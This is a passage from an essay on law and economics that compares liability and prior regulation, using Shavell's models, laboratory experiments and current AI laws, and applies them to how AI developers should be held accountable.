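Liability can also cost less to administer. Shavell (2012) points out that regulators check conduct whether or not anything goes wrong, while courts applying a negligence rule examine it only after harm. If 1,000 companies each have a 0.5% chance of an accident in a year, a regulator has 1,000 companies to inspect and the courts have about five cases. The courts can therefore examine each case in more detail.

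Shavell argues that existing law broadly follows this logic. Liability deals with most ordinary accidents, while regulation plays a large part in controlling serious hazards to health and the environment.

### How much care is worth taking

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expresses the first three considerations mathematically. A company spends x on care, meaning any precaution that lowers the probability p(x) of an accident. An accident would cause harm h. The best amount of care for society is the one that minimises

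x + p(x) × h

At that point, spending one more euro on care would prevent exactly one euro of expected harm.

Suppose that care costs €1 million and cuts the chance of a €100 million harm from 2% to 0.5%. Expected harm falls from €2 million to €0.5 million, a saving of €1.5 million, which is more than the care costs. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has the same costs and benefits from care as society does, so it takes care.

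Now suppose the company has assets of only €50 million. It can't pay more than that, so care lowers its expected payments from €1 million to €0.25 million. The saving of €0.75 million is less than the cost of care, so the company doesn't pay for it. Lawyers call a company or person in this position "judgment proof". Shavell (1986) notes in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that firms as well as individuals can cause harm beyond their assets and insurance. Like the fund managers who shared in gains but not losses, they bear only part of the risk they create.

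The chance of escaping a lawsuit has a similar effect. If a company has assets y and victims would sue with probability q, it minimises

x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

In the example, taking care saves the company money only if q times the smaller amount is more than about €67 million. A company with €100 million but only a 60% chance of being sued has €60 million at stake, so it too takes no care. Courts could make up for missed lawsuits by awarding higher damages in the cases they hear, but this wouldn't help if the company had no money left to pay.

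### Paying for every harm or only for carelessness

Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that both rules lead to the right amount of care if the company can pay and the court sets the standard correctly. In the example, a company that takes no care can expect to pay €2 million under either rule. Taking care lowers its total expected cost to €1.5 million under strict liability and €1 million under negligence.

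A negligence rule also gives companies with fewer assets a reason to take care, because a careful company pays no damages. Care is worthwhile for any company with more than €50 million in assets, compared with about €67 million under strict liability.

However, a negligence rule requires the court to decide what precautions the company should have taken and whether it took them, and hindsight can distort that judgement. Companies may also take on too many risky projects, because those that take the required care don't pay for the harm that remains. Suppose a project would earn €1.2 million before the cost of care, care costs €1 million, and the remaining expected harm is €0.5 million. Under negligence, the company goes ahead and makes €0.2 million, but society is €0.3 million worse off. Under strict liability, the company would drop the project because it would also have to pay for the remaining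 harm.

### One standard for every company

A safety standard applies to a company whether or not it could pay for an accident. But the regulator in Shavell's model does not know how much harm each company could do, so it has to set the same standard for all of them.

Suppose half of companies could cause €20 million of harm and the other half €200 million, while the cost of care and its effect on the odds of harm are the same as before. Care is worthwhile only for the high-risk companies. The table shows the expected cost of care and harm combined, in millions of euros.

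| | Low-risk company | High-risk company | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible result | 0.4 (no care) | 2.0 (care) | 1.2 |
| Strict liability, assets of 50 | 0.4 (no care) | 4.0 (no care) | 2.2 |
| Strict liability, assets of 100 | 0.4 (no care) | 2.0 (care) | 1.2 |
| Regulation: everyone must take care | 1.1 (care) | 2.0 (care) | 1.55 |

The standard wastes €0.7 million on each low-risk company, but it is still much better than liability if companies have only €50 million. If they have €100 million, liability is better, because high-risk companies have enough to lose that they take care, and low-risk companies can save their money.

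Shavell finds that using both a safety standard and liability is usually best. The standard sets a minimum, and liability gives the riskiest companies a reason to exceed it. Regulators can then set a lower standard than they would without liability, which saves low-risk companies some money. But if companies have very few assets or rarely face lawsuits, liability won't lead any of them to exceed the standard. Liability is enough by itself only when companies would always face a lawsuit and could always pay.

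This assumes that companies understand their own risks. Shavell also considers a risk that officials understand better than companies do, such as a hazard common to a whole industry. Companies that underestimate it will take too little care even if they can pay for all the harm they cause, and a standard can correct this.

Another remedy is to require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can shut out companies with few assets whose activities would have been worthwhile. Insurance also has mixed effects on care. In the first example, an insurer covering the whole €100 million would have to charge a careless company at least €2 million and a careful one at least €0.5 million. The lower premium gives the company a reason to take care, but only if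 the insurer can check its precautions. Otherwise the insurer has to charge both the same, and taking care saves the company nothing.

### Liability in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that liability affects behaviour less than the model predicts, partly because many people take care even when they aren't liable. Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, studied 180 students in Jena, Germany, who each started with 40 points. Each round had a 5% chance of an accident that would cost another participant all their points, either 30 or 50. A student could pay one point to cut this chance to 1%. Students made at most five such decisions before starting again with a new endowment. The table shows how often they paid for care.

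| Rule | Prediction | Victim could lose 30 points | Victim could lose 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 47% | 53% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 68% | 64% |
| Negligence | 100% | 69% | 72% |

Both liability rules significantly increased care, and the difference between them was not significant. Without liability, students who rated themselves as more selfish took less care. This link was absent under both liability rules, which suggests that liability mainly changed the behaviour of people who would otherwise have cared little about the victim.

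Small stakes may partly explain why students didn't take more care. Under strict liability, paying for care left a student only 0.2 to 0.6 points better off on average, or 3 to 10 cents. A company with millions at stake would have more reason to work out whether care was worth paying for.

Students who could not fully compensate the victim took about as much care as those who could. The model predicted this, although it seems to contradict Shavell's account of judgment-proof companies. Even the students who could not pay in full had at least 35 points to lose. Taking care cost one point and lowered the chance of that loss by four percentage points, which saved them at least 1.4 points on average. The model predicts that students would skip care under strict liability only if they had fewer than 25 points, and nobody in the experiment had that few.

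*Efficiency of sharing liability rules* (Garcia, Jacob and Lambert, 2021) tested players who could not always pay what they owed. In the experiment, 240 students in Strasbourg played in pairs that jointly caused harm in each of 20 rounds. The harm was certain, and was 500 points if neither player invested in reducing it. Each player owed half of the remaining harm. In some pairs, a player who could pay also had to cover any amount that the other could not. The table shows average investments in those pairs, where the best investment for society was about 13 points per player.

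| Assets (richer / poorer player) | Richer player, round 1 | Richer player, round 20 | Poorer player, round 1 | Poorer player, round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 / 55 | 16.0 | 12.4 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| 120 / 20 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| 80 / 20 | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0 |

The model predicted that both players in the last row would invest nothing, because they were better off losing all their assets than paying to reduce the harm. Participants did invest at first, but almost all of them had stopped by the end. A short experiment could therefore miss much of the effect of insolvency. The harm in Strasbourg was also certain and repeated, which made it easier for participants to learn that they were better off not investing than if the harm had been a rare accident.

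The arrangement in the middle row could arise when a rich AI developer and a small company using its system cause harm together. Making the richer player cover the other's shortfall was predicted to raise the richer player's average investment from 16.1 to 19.6, but richer players invested about the same with this rule (15.9) as without it (15.5). The poorer players invested more than predicted, which left less harm for the richer ones to prevent.

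New technologies add another difficulty, because nobody knows the probability of an accident. Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter (2016) found in *Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules* that people whose liability was limited to their assets invested heavily in prevention on average when they knew the odds, but invested less when the odds were uncertain. When liability was unlimited, uncertainty made people invest more. If companies react the same way, limited assets may be a bigger problem for unfamiliar risks than for familiar ones.

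Lampach and colleagues also explain why limited assets do not always reduce care. A company can't lose money in an accident that it has already spent on prevention, so victims in effect bear part of the cost of prevention. This effect is small when accidents are rare. In the example with €1 million of care, it lowers the assets a company needs for care to be worthwhile from €66.7 million to €66.3 million.

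Legal duties may also influence people who don't expect to pay much. Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019), in *Laws and Norms*, compared strict liability, negligence and no law in an experiment where people could gain at a stranger's expense. Some participants faced penalties too weak to deter a purely selfish person. *Laws and Norms* reports that liability strengthened people's concern for others, and that strict liability seemed to do so more than negligence. The students in Jena showed no such difference between the two rules. The results of an earlier experiment by Kornhauser and Schotter (1990), which Angelova and colleagues discuss, favoured negligence. Under strict liability, participants took too much care at first and too little later. The experiment had no real victims, so concern for others could not affect the result.

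These experiments compared liability rules with each other or with no liability. None included a regulator who could set a minimum standard or refuse permission, so they test only the liability side of Shavell's comparison.

### When current laws judge AI developers

Lawmakers have chosen several different moments to judge AI developers. The table shows five laws as they stood in early December 2026.

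| Law | Status | Main duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties starting in stages | Show that high-risk systems meet safety requirements | Before sale or use |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Compensate people harmed by defective products | After harm |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | Mostly during use |
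| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Mostly during use |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | Mostly during use |

The details of the California and New York laws come from The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026), and the details of the Illinois audits come from "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

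The EU AI Act comes closest to prior approval. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, the provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets requirements such as risk management and human oversight. But providers carry out this assessment themselves for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, and an outside body must be involved only in certain cases, including some biometric systems. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so the original date may no longer hold.

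The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but they don't have to prove negligence. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or that it caused the harm. In Shavell's terms, this raises the probability that an injured person can successfully sue. The directive covers injuries, property damage and some data loss, but not purely financial losses or discrimination.

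The three state laws mostly fall between approval and liability. None of the duties in the table requires a developer to get an official's permission before releasing a model or to compensate victims. An audit examines how a developer behaves while its models are in use, whether or not they have harmed anyone. An incident report comes after something has gone wrong, but it may arrive in time to prevent a repeat or a more serious accident.

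Reports and audits can also improve both regulation and liability. They give officials information that only the developer would otherwise have, and they may help victims trace harm to its source. In the example with €100 million of harm, a company that could pay in full would not take care if the chance of a lawsuit was 50%, because care would save it only €0.75 million. If better records raised that chance to 80%, care would save it €1.2 million, which is more than care costs.

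But this makes honest reporting costly for the developer. Fines under the RAISE Act reach $1 million for a first violation, and the reporting duty applies to developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. If a report would add more than $1 million to a developer's expected legal costs, the fine alone would not make reporting worthwhile. Whistleblower protections, which the California law includes, make it riskier for a developer not to report.

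An audit resembles the early rewards in the Tilburg experiment in that the auditor judges decisions before anyone knows whether they will end badly. But the experiment doesn't show how developers will respond to audits. Its agents were students making five small investments, whereas a developer has lawyers, insurers and investors, and can contest a judgement in court or lobby to change the rules. The experiment also didn't test prior approval.

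### The case for liability

The main argument for holding AI developers liable is that nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do, so a safety standard covers only the risks that officials have thought of. Strict liability can make developers pay for harm that nobody predicted, which gives them a reason to look for unknown risks before their customers find them. Developers are well placed to do this because they train the models and can test them first.

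Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can generally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence protects companies from unpredictable claims, but it also weakens liability for risks that nobody could have identified beforehand, which liability is supposed to handle better than regulation.

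Liability can prevent harm if a developer expects to pay for it, so critics are only partly right that it comes too late when harm is irreversible. But compensation cannot undo a death, and the threat of paying is weak when the possible harm far exceeds any company's assets.

Suppose a developer worth €100 billion could cause a disaster costing €10 trillion, and a €5 million precaution would lower the probability by one in a million. The precaution would reduce the expected harm to society by €10 million, but it would reduce the developer's expected payments by only €100,000, because the developer can't lose more than its €100 billion. Even one of the world's richest companies can therefore be judgment proof, meaning unable to pay full damages, if the possible harm is large enough. A disaster might also leave nobody able to sue.

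### The case for approval

Prior approval can stop a dangerous system before anyone uses it, and it does not depend on how much the developer could pay after a disaster. This is a strong argument for requiring approval where the worst outcome is very large and irreversible. Liability has a better chance of working for smaller harms that victims can trace, such as damage to a customer's property.

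Approval before use works well only if the regulator knows enough to judge the risks. The Dutch central bank relied largely on information from foreign supervisors when it approved the ABN Amro takeover, and an AI regulator might similarly depend on tests that the developer designed and ran. A regulator that doesn't know which systems are dangerous may delay safe ones and approve harmful ones.

An approval process can also encourage developers to produce whatever documents the assessor wants, even if they have little to do with safety. A well-written safety case could also mislead an assessor, since the more persuasive explanations in the forecasting tournament were no better at predicting events.

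Lawmakers must also decide whether approval should protect a developer from later lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that it sometimes should, because innovations can benefit society more than they benefit the company behind them. Suppose an AI tool would save its users €5 million and earn its developer €1 million, but the developer expects €1.5 million in legal costs. The developer won't release the tool, even if the expected harm is much smaller than the benefit. Schwartzstein and Shleifer propose setting safety standards in advance, based on information about how risky companies are. Companies that met these standards would face less liability, or in some situations none.

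Protecting developers from liability when they meet a required standard could encourage useful AI systems, but full protection would also remove their legal reason to do more than the standard requires. That is a serious loss if the standard overlooks an important risk. Reducing liability without removing it would be safer while regulators are learning which precautions work.

Better measurements could help with both approaches. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring an AI system's agency from its internal activity. They define agency as how rigidly the system holds to its preferences, how far it works without supervision and how persistently it pursues its goals. Regulators could then test systems before release, set lower limits for sensitive uses and prohibit systems above a certain level of agency. Insurers could charge more for systems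 with more agency, which would give developers a financial reason to choose safer designs.

Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that their approach still needs testing. Insurance based on it would encourage care only if its measurements reflected the real risk. If they didn't, compulsory insurance could still compensate victims, but a developer would pay the same premium for a dangerous system as for a safe one with the same score.
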